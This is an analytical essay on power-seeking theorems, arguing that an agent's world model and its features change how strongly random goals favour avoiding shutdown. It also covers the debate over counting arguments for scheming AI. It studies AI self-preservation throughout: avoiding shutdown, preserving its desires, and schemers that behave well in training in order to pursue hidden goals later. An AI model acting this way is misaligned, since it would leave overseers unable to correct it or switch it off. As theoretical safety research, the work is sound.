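Suppose γ is 0.9 and the room is one step away, so that V is 10. If shutdown has value 20 and the room has value 1, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and going to the room is worth 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9, so the agent shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going to the room is worth 0.9 × 20 × 10 = 180, so the agent goes to the room. The same reasoning works for any recurrent state with V above 1. If shutting down was best, shutdown must have had the higher value, and after the swap the agent can collect that value repeatedly in the recurrent state.

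Swapping with different recurrent states moves the high value to different states, so the resulting goals are distinct. If n reachable recurrent states have V above 1, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit inside the training-compatible set favour avoiding shutdown. The bound therefore rises as γ approaches 1 and more recurrent states qualify. As in Montezuma's Revenge, a goal that gives zero to everything in the new region has to be excluded, because no swap can change it.

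### What the bound for trained agents assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, so their theorem does not cover an agent that avoids shutdown by habit. They also represent the goal as a reward function and assume that the agent acts optimally for it in a finite MDP, which brings back much of what Turner and Tadepalli had removed.

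They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, which turns a share of goals into a probability. Nothing in the proof supports this assumption, and the counting result doesn't depend on it.

The result depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative. Suppose all the values are between −2 and −1, γ is 0.9, and every alternative to shutdown means staying on forever. Shutting down then gives a return of at least −1.8, while staying on gives at most −9, so every permutation favours shutdown. Adding 3 to each value would make them all positive, and every permutation would then favour staying on. The constant matters because the agent stops collecting rewards when it shuts down. In the 2021 model, the agent keeps collecting the terminal state's reward forever, so adding a constant to every state's reward never changes the best policy.

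Finally, they assume a large change between training and the new situation, meaning that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. The values settled in training therefore don't affect its decision in the new state. But this assumption still allows the agent to have had a route into the new region during training that it never took. If a swap put a large, repeatable reward at the end of that route, the agent's training behaviour would no longer be optimal in the long run, and the new goal wouldn't be training-compatible in that sense. For the proof to work, either there must be no such route, or compatibility must depend only on the rewards the agent received in training.

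### The list that stays fixed

Dropping the optimality assumption changes which agents the theorems cover, but it doesn't determine which outcomes count as distinct. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on these theorems in an argument about human override of AI systems, makes the related point that the retargetability result covers more decision rules, but "tends to" still refers to orbits of objectives rather than to any particular agent.

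Those orbits come from permuting a fixed list of d items. Turner and Tadepalli leave open what the items are. Krakovna and Kramar define a goal in terms of the agent's internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, but then replace it with a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. Writing down the list requires a state abstraction, meaning a choice about which detailed situations count as the same. That choice can come from the agent's own world model, but the theorems don't require it to.

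Suppose a cleaning robot in an unfamiliar building can either shut down or go to one of nine rooms and stay there. If each room is a separate recurrent state with V above 1, n is 9 and at least 9/10 of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. If the robot's world model merges all nine rooms into one state, "on in the new building", n is 1 and the bound falls to 1/2, even though the building and the shutdown mechanism are the same.

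These bounds are exact for some goals, such as one that gives a single outcome value 1 and the others value 0. With nine separate rooms, this goal has ten versions, and the robot stays on under nine of them. Merging the rooms leaves two versions, and the robot stays on under one.

For other goals, the robot may avoid shutdown more often than the bound requires. If the merged rooms and shutdown have values 3 and 2, in either order, and γ is 0.9, shutting down is worth at most 2.7 and staying on at least 18, so staying on is better in both versions. This is because the robot gets reward at every step while on but only once for shutting down, not because of the number of outcomes on each side. If being off also gave reward at every step, as in the 2021 model, staying on would be better in one version and shutting down in the other.

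The list also determines which situations are new. In CoinRun, Krakovna and Kramar treat a level with the coin in an unusual place as a state that training never visited. If the agent's network ignores where the coin is, the agent may represent that level as the same state as one it has already played. Training would then already have fixed the agent's values there, so they would not be free to permute. Shutdown isn't new to the agent either if it represents being switched off and the ordinary end of a training episode as the same event. A coarse world model can therefore make the theorem inapplicable, as well as lowering its bound.

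Thorstad's Dreamland has a similar effect. If choosing shutdown leads to a network of harmless states that the agent can keep revisiting, those states can also yield reward repeatedly, and Krakovna and Kramar's proof no longer applies.

Montezuma's Revenge is an example that involves no merging or splitting. At the start of the game, the agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the items on the list are immediate actions, an agent that greedily maximises the reward for its first action will die under most permutations, because four of the five actions don't take it down. If the items are the final screens that the agent can reach, most permutations favour going down, because the agent must survive to reach nearly all of those screens. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over actions seems less concerning and less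 useful in practice than retargetability over final outcomes. That is a sensible reason to prefer the list of outcomes, but it isn't part of the theorem, which applies equally well to both lists.

Anyone who chooses to count outcomes must still decide whether to permute the rewards that designers could use in training or the goals that the agent could learn. Turner and Tadepalli permute the rewards in their analysis of reinforcement learning because they treat retargetability as a property of the training process. Krakovna and Kramar permute the learned goals.

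Counting the designers' rewards and counting the robot's possible goals can give different results for the same robot. Suppose the nine rooms look identical to its camera and it can't keep track of which one it is in. The designers can tell the rooms apart, and they reward either one particular room or shutdown. If the reward is in any of the rooms, the robot does better by staying on and wandering between them than by shutting down, so nine of the ten possible rewards train it to stay on. But the robot learns the same goal from all nine, which is to be on. Its own model allows only two goals of this kind, being on and being off, and the second favours shutdown. The robot therefore avoids shutdown under 9/10 of the designers' rewards but only 1/2 of its own possible goals.

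## Goals that depend only on features of the world model

The counts so far let a goal assign each item on the list a value independently of the others. Real objectives are rarely that flexible. Pac-Man gets points for eating dots, and a football program gets points for touchdowns. In a 2022 blog post about realistic objectives, Turner argued that people reward agents for features like these. A feature is a property of a state that a representation records and a goal can depend on. Most permutations of an objective based on features would give one state a high value and a similar state a low one, without following any simple rule. Turner thought such goals would be practically impossible to specify in an environment with a trillion states.

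The simplest feature-based goal is a weighted sum. If φ(s) lists the features of state s as k numbers, the goal consists of k weights, and

V(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_kφ_k(s)

A weighted sum of features is a very restrictive special case of V(s) = U(φ(s)). Ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of situation. If each kind can have its own value, 1,024 different values can be assigned in more than 10^2,639 ways. A weighted sum has only ten weights, and ten different weights can be assigned to the features in 3,628,800 ways. It also can't represent a preference for exactly one of two things. If a cherry and an apple are worth 1 each, both together are worth 2.

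### Shapes on a grid

In Turner's first example, an agent on a small grid can go left or right. On the left it can settle on an unmarked square or one marked with a triangle. On the right it can settle on an unmarked square or one marked with a circle or a star. The agent maximises its average reward, so only the square where it settles matters.

If every square can have its own value, there are two places to settle on the left and three on the right. The theorem then guarantees that going right is at least as good as going left under at least half of the permutations.

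If the goal depends only on the shape under the agent, there are three features, one for each shape. An unmarked square has the features (0, 0, 0), so it is always worth 0. Each side has one such square, so these squares give no reason to prefer either side. That leaves one shape on the left and two on the right, which raises the guarantee to 2/3. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, the circle or the star has the highest weight in four of the six arrangements. If all the weights are negative, the agent does best on an unmarked square, so the two sides tie in all six arrangements.

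The guarantee rises because Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires the swap that makes one copy of the smaller set to leave the other copies unchanged. When squares have separate values, both copies of the left-hand set include the unmarked square on the right, so each swap changes the other copy. When only shapes count, no swap of features changes (0, 0, 0), so the circle and the star provide two separate copies.

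Features can also weaken the tendency, as merging outcomes can. If an agent can survive in 1,000 ways and die in one, a representation that records only "alive" or "dead" reduces the ratio of survival outcomes to death outcomes from 1,000:1 to 1:1.

### When swapping states also swaps features

In a large environment, nobody can list every combination of features the agent could reach. Turner therefore asks when a known symmetry between states guarantees a symmetry between features. Let σ be a permutation that swaps pairs of states and carries everything on the left into something on the right. Let τ be a permutation that swaps pairs of features. The sufficient condition is

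φ(σ(s)) = τ(φ(s)) for every state s

Permuting the states and then extracting the features gives the same result as extracting the features and then permuting them. On the grid, σ swaps the triangle with the circle and one unmarked square with the other, while τ swaps the first two features. The triangle has the features (1, 0, 0). Swapping the first two gives (0, 1, 0), which are the features of the circle.

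The condition works because swapping the weights and the features in the same way leaves a weighted sum unchanged. After τ swaps the weights, each state has the value its partner under σ had before, so a goal that favoured the left now favours the right. The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary states.

Coordinates can also meet the condition. Suppose the features are an agent's x and y positions, going up leads to (0, 1), and going right leads to (1, 0). If going up is best, y has a higher weight than x, and swapping the weights makes going right best. So going right is best under at least half of the permutations.

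In another of Turner's grids, the agent can reach (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) by going left, or (1, 0) and (1, 1) by going right. The two sides are mirror images with the same number of places, but swapping coordinates doesn't map the left set into the right one. For example, (−1, 0) becomes (0, −1), which isn't on the right. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and its conclusion would be false. If both weights are −1, the agent goes left because it can get 2 there and at most −1 on the right. Swapping the weights doesn't change this, since they are equal.

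We could restore the balance by also allowing sign changes. Multiplying both weights by −1 turns every goal that favours the left into one that favours the right. But this only makes sense if the system could as easily have disliked a feature as liked it, and we can't determine that from the layout of the grid.

The signs of the weights also determine whether the agent needs to survive in Turner's example from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource, so it has to survive. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and losing the game then doesn't reduce its reward. Swapping weights never changes how many are positive, so either every reward function in an orbit favours survival or none does. The prediction that the agent will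 try to survive therefore depends on whether designers would choose at least one positive weight, and they usually would.

One reader objected that an agent with negative weights might still seek power if it started with many resources, because it would want to stop its opponent from interfering while it got rid of those resources. Turner agreed that this would happen in some games, but he had assumed a fixed opponent, and an ordinary game of StarCraft II starts with few resources.

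### Histories and states

Using the same approach, Turner finds no instrumental convergence for goals that depend on the full history of actions and observations, strong convergence for goals that depend only on the history of observations, and moderate convergence for goals that depend on states. Convergence therefore strengthens when goals no longer depend on actions, but weakens when they depend on states instead of the history of observations.

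Suppose an agent makes ten choices, each between two actions. At the first choice, one action kills it, after which it observes the same thing whatever actions follow. If it survives, each of the 512 combinations of later choices takes it through a different sequence of rooms, ending in one of ten rooms.

| What the goal depends on | Survival outcomes | Death outcomes | Share of orderings favouring survival |
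|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 512 | 1 | 512/513 |
| Final state only | 10 | 1 | 10/11 |

The first row has the same structure as Ofer's log that keeps recording after shutdown. Ignoring actions merges all 512 ways of being dead into one outcome, but it merges none of the ways of being alive, because each surviving history has its own observations. Ignoring the route as well then merges many of the surviving histories, while death is already a single outcome. The number of histories grows exponentially with episode length, but the number of rooms doesn't.

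The retargetability theorem also requires that the permuted goals are still ones the agent could have. In the first row, the balance between survival and death depended on swaps that exchange the value of one history ending in death with the value of one ending in survival. A goal that ignores actions must give all 512 deaths the same value, so a swap that changes only one of them produces a goal the agent could not have.

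A language-model agent has its own past actions in its input, but its goals belong in the first row only if the agent cares which actions it took even when everything it observes is the same.

### Features that a network learns

A person chose the shapes and coordinates in Turner's examples. Turner suspected that the commutation condition also has an important implication for how a good world model should represent its environment, but he wasn't sure what it was.

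Machine-learning researchers use a similar condition, called equivariance. In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), an encoder E turns an observation x into features, and g is a transformation of the observation, such as a rotation. The encoder is equivariant if

E(g·x) = ρ(g)E(x)

where ρ(g) is the matching transformation of the features. The model's predictions have to match as well, so that rotating both the situation and the action rotates the predicted result. The architecture enforces this, and a test after training compares the two sides of the equation. For flat images they agree to within the computer's rounding error, and for three-dimensional data they differ by about 1 part in 10,000.

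Here ρ(g) can rotate the features, which mixes them instead of swapping their labels. Turner's argument still works, because rotating the weights and the features together leaves a weighted sum unchanged. On the mirrored grid, a half-turn maps the left side into the right. But the argument is then about rotated goals, and even if a system could have had any permutation of its weights, it might not have been able to have every rotation of them.

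Shutdown is a harder case because no rotation of a camera image turns a robot that is off into one that is on. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that methods of this kind assume the symmetry in advance and work best where the assumption is right. Designers have good reason to build in the assumption that a cup is still a cup when upside down, but no similar reason to make a network represent being off as a relabelled version of being on.

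*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) describes an encoder that approximately commutes with actions, meaning that encoding the result of an action gives roughly the same features as encoding the starting situation and then applying a learned change. These changes are close to translations, so an action adds about the same amounts to the features wherever the agent starts. Under a weighted-sum goal, two opposite actions would then change the value by equal and opposite amounts, as on the mirrored grid, where swapping weights proves nothing.

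An encoder that gives every situation the same features commutes with everything, so commuting alone doesn't make features useful. To prevent this, the researchers also train a model to infer the agent's action from the features before and after it. In one test, the resulting encoder ignored a dot that moved at random, so a goal over its features couldn't depend on the dot's position.

Learned features are also hard to interchange, because the effect of a swap depends on their scale. Suppose a robot can either travel 2 kilometres or store 1 unit of energy, and its goal gives each kilometre and each unit of energy a weight of 1. The robot prefers the trip, and swapping the weights changes nothing because they are equal. If the network records distance in hundreds of kilometres, the same goal has weights of 100 for distance and 1 for energy. Swapping them makes the trip worth 0.02 and the energy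 worth 100, so the robot stores energy. The orbit of the same goal therefore depends on the unit in which the network records distance.

Overlapping features cause another problem. Suppose a cleaning robot has vacuumed half of a floor. If it shuts down, the house is quiet and the floor is half clean, so the features are (1, 0.5). If it stays on, the house is noisy and the floor ends up clean, so the features are (0, 1). Staying on is better only if cleanliness has more than twice the weight of quiet. Two positive weights can be assigned to the two features in two ways, and at most one of these meets the condition. If the weights are 3 and 2, both assignments favour shutdown. Each choice leads to one outcome, but the assignments don't split evenly between them because shutting down provides some of both features.

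These examples all assume a weighted sum of features. A sufficiently flexible function of continuous features could give unrelated values to any two points, which would bring back the full count over states. How much features restrict an agent's goals therefore depends on both the features and how simple a function of them training produces.

### When new situations share features with training

Features cause a serious problem for Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible theorem. The theorem relies on swapping the values of states that never occurred in training, which is harmless if each state has its own value. But if values come from features, a new state can share its features with training states, and changing its value then requires changing a weight that also applies to those states.

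Suppose the cleaning robot's world model has two features, quiet and clean. In each training episode, the robot chose once between a quiet house and a clean floor, and it learned to choose quiet. In a new building, it can either shut down, which gives it quiet once, or keep cleaning, which gives it a clean floor at every step from the next one onward. As in the earlier example, γ is 0.9, so the repeated reward counts ten times as much as a single one.

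| Weight on quiet | Weight on clean | Best choice in training | Value of shutting down | Value of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Quiet | 18 | 9 |
| 1 | 20 | Clean | 0.9 | 180 |

If each state had its own value, the second row would be another training-compatible goal, and at least half of the orbit would favour staying on. When value depends only on features, the swap also reverses the robot's choice in training, so the second goal is not training-compatible. The only goal left in the orbit favours shutdown.

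This doesn't make shutdown likely in general. A robot with weights of 5 and 1 would also have chosen quiet in training, but it would stay on in the new building, where shutting down is worth 4.5 and staying on is worth 9. If training had taught the robot to prefer a clean floor, every compatible goal with positive weights would favour staying on, which is a stronger result than the theorem gives. In both cases the prediction comes entirely from what the robot learned about quiet and cleanliness, not from permutations.

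Swaps still work for features that always occurred together in training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the end was worth the weight on the coin plus the weight on the end. Swapping the two weights leaves that sum unchanged, but the swap can change where the agent goes when the coin is somewhere else.

Thorstad describes a similar case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value keys for their own sake. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. On the features view, one reason he might be right is that more varied training separates more features, which leaves fewer swaps that preserve the agent's behaviour in training.

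Shutdown might have its own feature, "off", that never occurred in training. Training would then leave its weight undetermined, but a swap involves two features, and if the other one is familiar, the swap may disturb something the robot has learned. For example, a robot that learned not to clean where it might break a vase has to give an unbroken vase more weight than a clean floor. This preference can reverse if a swap gives the clean floor the very high weight that "off" had. Swapping the weights of two new features doesn't affect training. The theorem therefore depends on how many new features the robot can reach, which may be none even in a building full of unvisited rooms.

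### From designers' rewards to internal goals

Turner's 2022 post treats the designers' reward as the agent's objective, which he now considers a mistake. In May 2023 he added a note calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to making AI systems safe. He now compares reward to a learning rate, which sets how strongly each experience changes the network.

Turner made a related criticism of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem in an online discussion with Krakovna, citing the example of a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. If a goal can give each state its own value, countless goals fit this training, including one that rewards only the bottom-left square in new mazes. Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to head for the top-right corner and look for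 cheese more strongly once there, because reward had reinforced both tendencies. The network behaved much as he predicted.

Krakovna replied that the set of compatible goals was meant to predict only whether an agent seeks power in a new situation, not exactly what it does. She also thought motivations such as heading for the corner could count as training-compatible goals in a broader sense. This reasonably defends the definition but doesn't fix the proof. Cheese and the corner are both features from training, so their weights also affect what the mouse does in the training mazes, which means values in new mazes can't be shuffled freely.

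The result can be restated for internal goals, without treating reward as the agent's objective. Let φ(s) be the features that a system's own world model records. At least as many of the goals in each orbit favour staying on as favour shutdown if:

1. The system chooses between predicted outcomes by a weighted sum of these features.
2. Some swap of states carries every shutdown outcome into an outcome of staying on, and it commutes with a swap of features.
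3. Whenever the system could have learned weights that favour shutdown, it could also have learned the swapped weights.

If there are n such swaps and they produce distinct goals, the majority is at least n to 1.

Turner would probably dispute the first condition for many trained networks. He doubts that realistic systems maximise a single quantity added up over time, and he and his colleagues suspected that the mouse's priorities changed with its position in the maze. He still expects goal-directed systems to show instrumental convergence, but not because of this theorem.

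The second condition fails for the half-cleaned floor, where no swap turns (1, 0.5) into (0, 1). Researchers with access to a network could check this condition for a particular pair of outcomes by comparing the outcomes' features. The third condition is harder to check because it concerns goals the system doesn't have. Reward influences which weights training can produce, so researchers could train copies of the same network with different rewards and see whether the swapped preferences ever appear.

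## From a count of outcomes to a probability

To work out how likely a system is to avoid shutdown, researchers would need to know both which outcomes its world model distinguishes and how likely training is to produce each possible goal over those outcomes. If Pac-Man's possible outcomes are one death and two fruits, he can rank them in six ways, four of which put a fruit first. If training is equally likely to produce any of the six rankings, the probability that he prefers to survive is 2/3. If each of the two rankings that put death first has a probability of only 1/100, the probability that he prefers to survive is 98/100.

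His world model is the same in both cases. It can determine the list of outcomes, but it doesn't record which other goals training might have produced. Krakovna and Kramar fill this gap by assuming that goals are drawn uniformly at random, while Tarsney tries to use weaker assumptions.

### Random utility functions

Tarsney considers an agent that maximises expected utility over a fixed, finite list of at least three outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. He calls its utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

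- **Symmetric:** swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely.
- **Regular:** every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The utilities don't have to be independent or evenly spread. Tarsney counts something as a convergent instrumental goal only if the result holds for every distribution of this kind.

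He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about and compares two positions in four ways. A lottery is in the interior of a set if every sufficiently similar lottery is also in the set.

| What the stronger position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
|---|---|
| All the weaker position's lotteries, and others | More likely to take the stronger |
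| All the weaker position's lotteries, in its interior | Almost certain to take the stronger |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and others | At least as likely to take the stronger |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, in its interior | More likely to take the stronger |

The third result is weaker because extra lotteries can be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is a relabelled copy of that lottery, and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going up is better whenever the first outcome has more utility than the second, and going down is better whenever the first has less. Since these two cases are equally likely, the extra choice doesn't make going down more likely to be better.

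Many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table, and Tarsney proves that no ranking could cover them all. With four outcomes, an agent might have to choose between ruling out one outcome, which leaves each of the others with probability 1/3, and raising the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. An agent that gives one outcome utility 0 and the rest utility 1 does better by ruling out the bad one, with an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that gives one outcome utility 1 and the rest utility 0 does better by making the good one more likely, with an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Both kinds of agent are compatible with symmetry, and regular distributions can come as close as we like to producing only one kind. To predict the choice, we have to know whether training tends to produce agents that are satisfied by most outcomes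 or by only a few.

Tarsney thinks his results are more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we divide outcomes finely enough. Pac-Man has absolute power if his model contains only the cherry, the apple and death, and he can reach each of them with certainty. If his model also records where the randomly moving ghosts end up, he no longer has absolute power, even though the maze is the same.

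### Symmetry over the agent's own outcomes

Whether a distribution over utility functions is symmetric depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose a distribution is symmetric and regular over cherry, apple and death, and we describe the same goals using a list with three separate deaths. All three deaths then always have the same utility. Swapping the cherry's utility with that of one death usually produces a function in which the deaths differ, and such functions have probability zero. The distribution is therefore neither symmetric nor regular over the longer list. Someone who assumes symmetry over three outcomes expects Pac-Man to prefer survival with probability 2/3, rather than the 2/5 expected by someone who assumes it over five. They disagree about his likely goals, not only about how to describe them.

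Using the agent's own list settles which of these assumptions we are making, but doesn't make it true. Tarsney justifies symmetry by our ignorance of the agent's goals. Knowing what the agent's world model distinguishes reduces that ignorance, because the same training often shapes both the model and the goals. A network trained only on reward may distinguish cherries from apples because their rewards differed, and merge all deaths because none of them earned any reward. That partition is evidence that the network's goals involve fruit, so it would be odd to treat death as just as likely as any other outcome to be its favourite. The inference is weaker for a model that learned its distinctions by predicting text, since it would have learned many of them whatever its designers later rewarded.

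### How easily could the values have been different?

Thorstad calls his main objection to the orbit argument "the motivational inertness of involution". An involution here is a permutation that only swaps pairs. Suppose an agent in the two-room environment values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping the values of shutdown and a right-hand state makes an agent that goes right. But the original agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from the existence of the swapped version. At most, we can learn something about agents that training might have produced instead.

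Thorstad doubts that it shows even that. In his example of the old lady, he allows that some people may have valued robbing her above helping her, but denies that different parents, genes and upbringing could easily have made him one of them. He thinks a superintelligent agent with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data could be in a similar position. He also points out that the theorem's model includes neither value learning nor a training environment.

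Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, but a theorem that leaves those choices out shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

A defender of the theorems can reply that AI training varies much more than one person's upbringing. Developers use different rewards, data and random starting points, and they can't specify a goal precisely. Retargeting requires only enough variation to change the system's choice, not that every permutation be equally likely.

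How much is enough follows from a small change to Turner and Tadepalli's proof. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown has n permuted versions that favour staying on, with no version shared between two such goals. If training is at least c times as likely to produce each version as the original, then

P(goal favours staying on) ≥ n × c × P(goal favours shutdown)

If ties are negligible, the probability that the system's goal favours staying on is at least nc/(1 + nc). Under full symmetry c is 1, so with nine rooms this lower bound is 9/10. The bound falls to 1/2 when c is 1/9, and to about 8% when c is 1/100. The true probability may be higher, but the permutation argument no longer supports that conclusion.

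The reply therefore has to show that n × c is well above 1. If researchers trained many copies of a network with different rewards, the swapped preferences would have to appear at least about 1/n as often as the preferences they replace, not just once. This requirement is much weaker than symmetry, and it is realistic where designers have no strong view about what they are rewarding. In Thorstad's example, c is tiny because nearly everything in an ordinary upbringing discourages robbery.

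The same formula supports Thorstad's point that a longer list of possible crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. If we split one crime into ten variants without learning anything new about his upbringing, there are ten times as many ways to rank a crime first, but each is on average a tenth as likely, so the total probability that he ranks a crime first is unchanged. With the right weighting, any partition fine enough to describe the goals gives the same answer. The choice of partition changes the answer only when we assume that its items are equally likely to be valued.

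### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow grants that an AI's desires are random. His superintelligent agent, Sia, has a desire of some strength for each possible world. These strengths are independent, have the same expected value, and are as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. In any single decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. But when there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers.

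Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, if desires also follow the same normal distribution. He measures this by

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. It equals 1 for an act with a certain result and falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. Spreading it averages together many independent desires, which makes an extreme total less likely, and the best act usually has an extreme total.

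The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. If Sia keeps hers, she can choose between a and b, but if she changes them, she will certainly take a. Even if she also cares whether her desires change, keeping them gives her the better of two random values, and changing them gives her only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow distinguishes this from a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices later. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

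All of this depends on how finely Sia divides worlds. Gallow assumes "grand worlds", which include the act she chose, so two acts never lead to the same world. Tarsney's inclusion result can't apply to grand worlds, because none of the lotteries available after one act is available after another. Gallow has a good reason for the assumption, since an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might mind taking a break to seize resources. But if we divide worlds by the agent's own model and its possible concerns, not every agent faces grand worlds. A Sia who cares only whether she ends up alive or dead has no reason to play roulette unless she prefers death, so randomly chosen desires are equally likely to favor playing or the safe option.

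The bias against chance also depends on the partition. Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen, go to the hall, or take a lift that stops at either of two floors with equal probability. If the robot's model treats the kitchen, the hall and the two floors as four separate worlds, then under normally distributed desires the kitchen is the best choice with probability 0.35 and the lift with probability 0.30. If the model also distinguishes which of four equally likely songs is playing in the kitchen, the kitchen's ‖P‖ falls from 1 to 1/2, below the lift's 0.71, and the probabilities become 0.29 for the kitchen and 0.33 for the lift.

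Gallow replied to a reader of an early draft that the place to object was how he spreads probabilities over desires, and he asked which distribution critics would use instead.

### Against indifference over goals

Some critics think we shouldn't start from any such distribution. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The reasoning, which Joe Carlsmith set out in a report, is that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific ones.

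Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning fails elsewhere. There are 100 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers in an addition problem, and 19,999 possible sums. Nearly all the functions that correctly answer 992 training problems are wrong on nearly every other problem. Yet a network trained on 992 problems learned to solve new ones. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Many such networks exist, but ordinary training avoids them.

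Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" makes anything 50% likely. The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we pick the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random.

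The agent's own ontology might seem to solve this problem by providing one correct division. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which could help. If a system had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained its behaviour, indifference over goals written in its own concepts might be legitimate. Belrose and Pope reject both Huemer's restriction and the goal slot. They think talk of an AI's goals summarises patterns in its behaviour, and that training rarely produces a planner that could serve any goal, because so much flexibility takes a lot of resources. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still want to save some form of indifference.

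Even if the system has a goal slot, Huemer's restriction only specifies which possibilities to treat as equally likely. It gives no reason to think training would make them equally likely. Similarly, in Bertrand's paradox, if a machine picks chords of a circle by their midpoints, the probability that a chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/4 only if the machine picks midpoints uniformly over the disk.

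Carlsmith replied that if there is evidence that training disfavours schemers, critics should present it directly. Such evidence could make schemers look unlikely even if counting would worry someone who knew nothing about training. It is fair to separate this evidence from the count, since a count is at most a starting point for estimating a probability.

A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that the starting point is still bad because friendly goals are rare in almost any space of goals. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replies that evolution easily produces legs, even though only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

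One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites a result that shows how strong this kind of selection can be in AI training. In CoinRun, an agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but it stopped doing so once researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes. Many other strange goals would also have fitted the new training data, but the agent didn't learn them.

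### Simple goals and the concepts available

The main alternative to indifference is to give simpler goals more weight. If a goal takes ℓ bits to describe, a simplicity prior gives it a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Turner and Ofer both suggested something similar in their argument about the action log.

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin". Suppose a system's specification has 10 bits. A 3-bit description leaves 7 bits free, so 128 specifications fit it, while an 8-bit description leaves 2 bits free, so only 4 fit. A uniform count of specifications therefore favours the 3-bit description by 32 to 1. By this reasoning, a correct count never implied that networks would fail to generalise, because simple functions correspond to more parameter settings. This corrects the counting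 method by counting specifications instead of outcomes, so the correction doesn't apply to a count of Pac-Man's orderings.

Simplicity also does not necessarily favour the goals designers want. Byrnes points out that "pick the goal randomly at initialization" is a fairly short specification. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely things, then calling a goal simple just means calling it likely.

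The length of a goal's description depends on the concepts available in the language. For example, two warehouse robots might have world models that each record 64 yes-or-no features, so that naming one feature takes 6 bits. Both models have a feature for "parcel delivered", but only the first has one for "switched off by the operator". The second has to describe that situation by combining eight features, such as the motors being still, the screen being dark and the operator standing at the panel. This takes 48 bits, ignoring the bits needed to join the features.

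| Goal | Length in first model | Length in second model |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Switched off by the operator | 6 bits | 48 bits |

In the first model, the simplicity prior gives the two goals equal weight. In the second, it favours delivering the parcel by 2^42 to 1, or about 4.4 trillion to 1. Yet both models can distinguish a robot that the operator has switched off from one that is still running, so robots using the two models can have the same partition of outcomes. The ontology affects the weighting because some distinctions have their own feature and others don't, and a list of outcomes doesn't show which.

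A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* similarly relies on description length, imagining an idealised agent whose values come from random bit strings, with shorter strings more likely. The post's author replies that there is probably no single privileged way to encode values, though some encodings look stranger than others.

In information theory, the usual answer is that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, the number of bits needed to define one language's terms in the other. That amount is negligible for a file of a billion bits, but for the two robots the difference is 42 bits, seven times the length of the shorter description.

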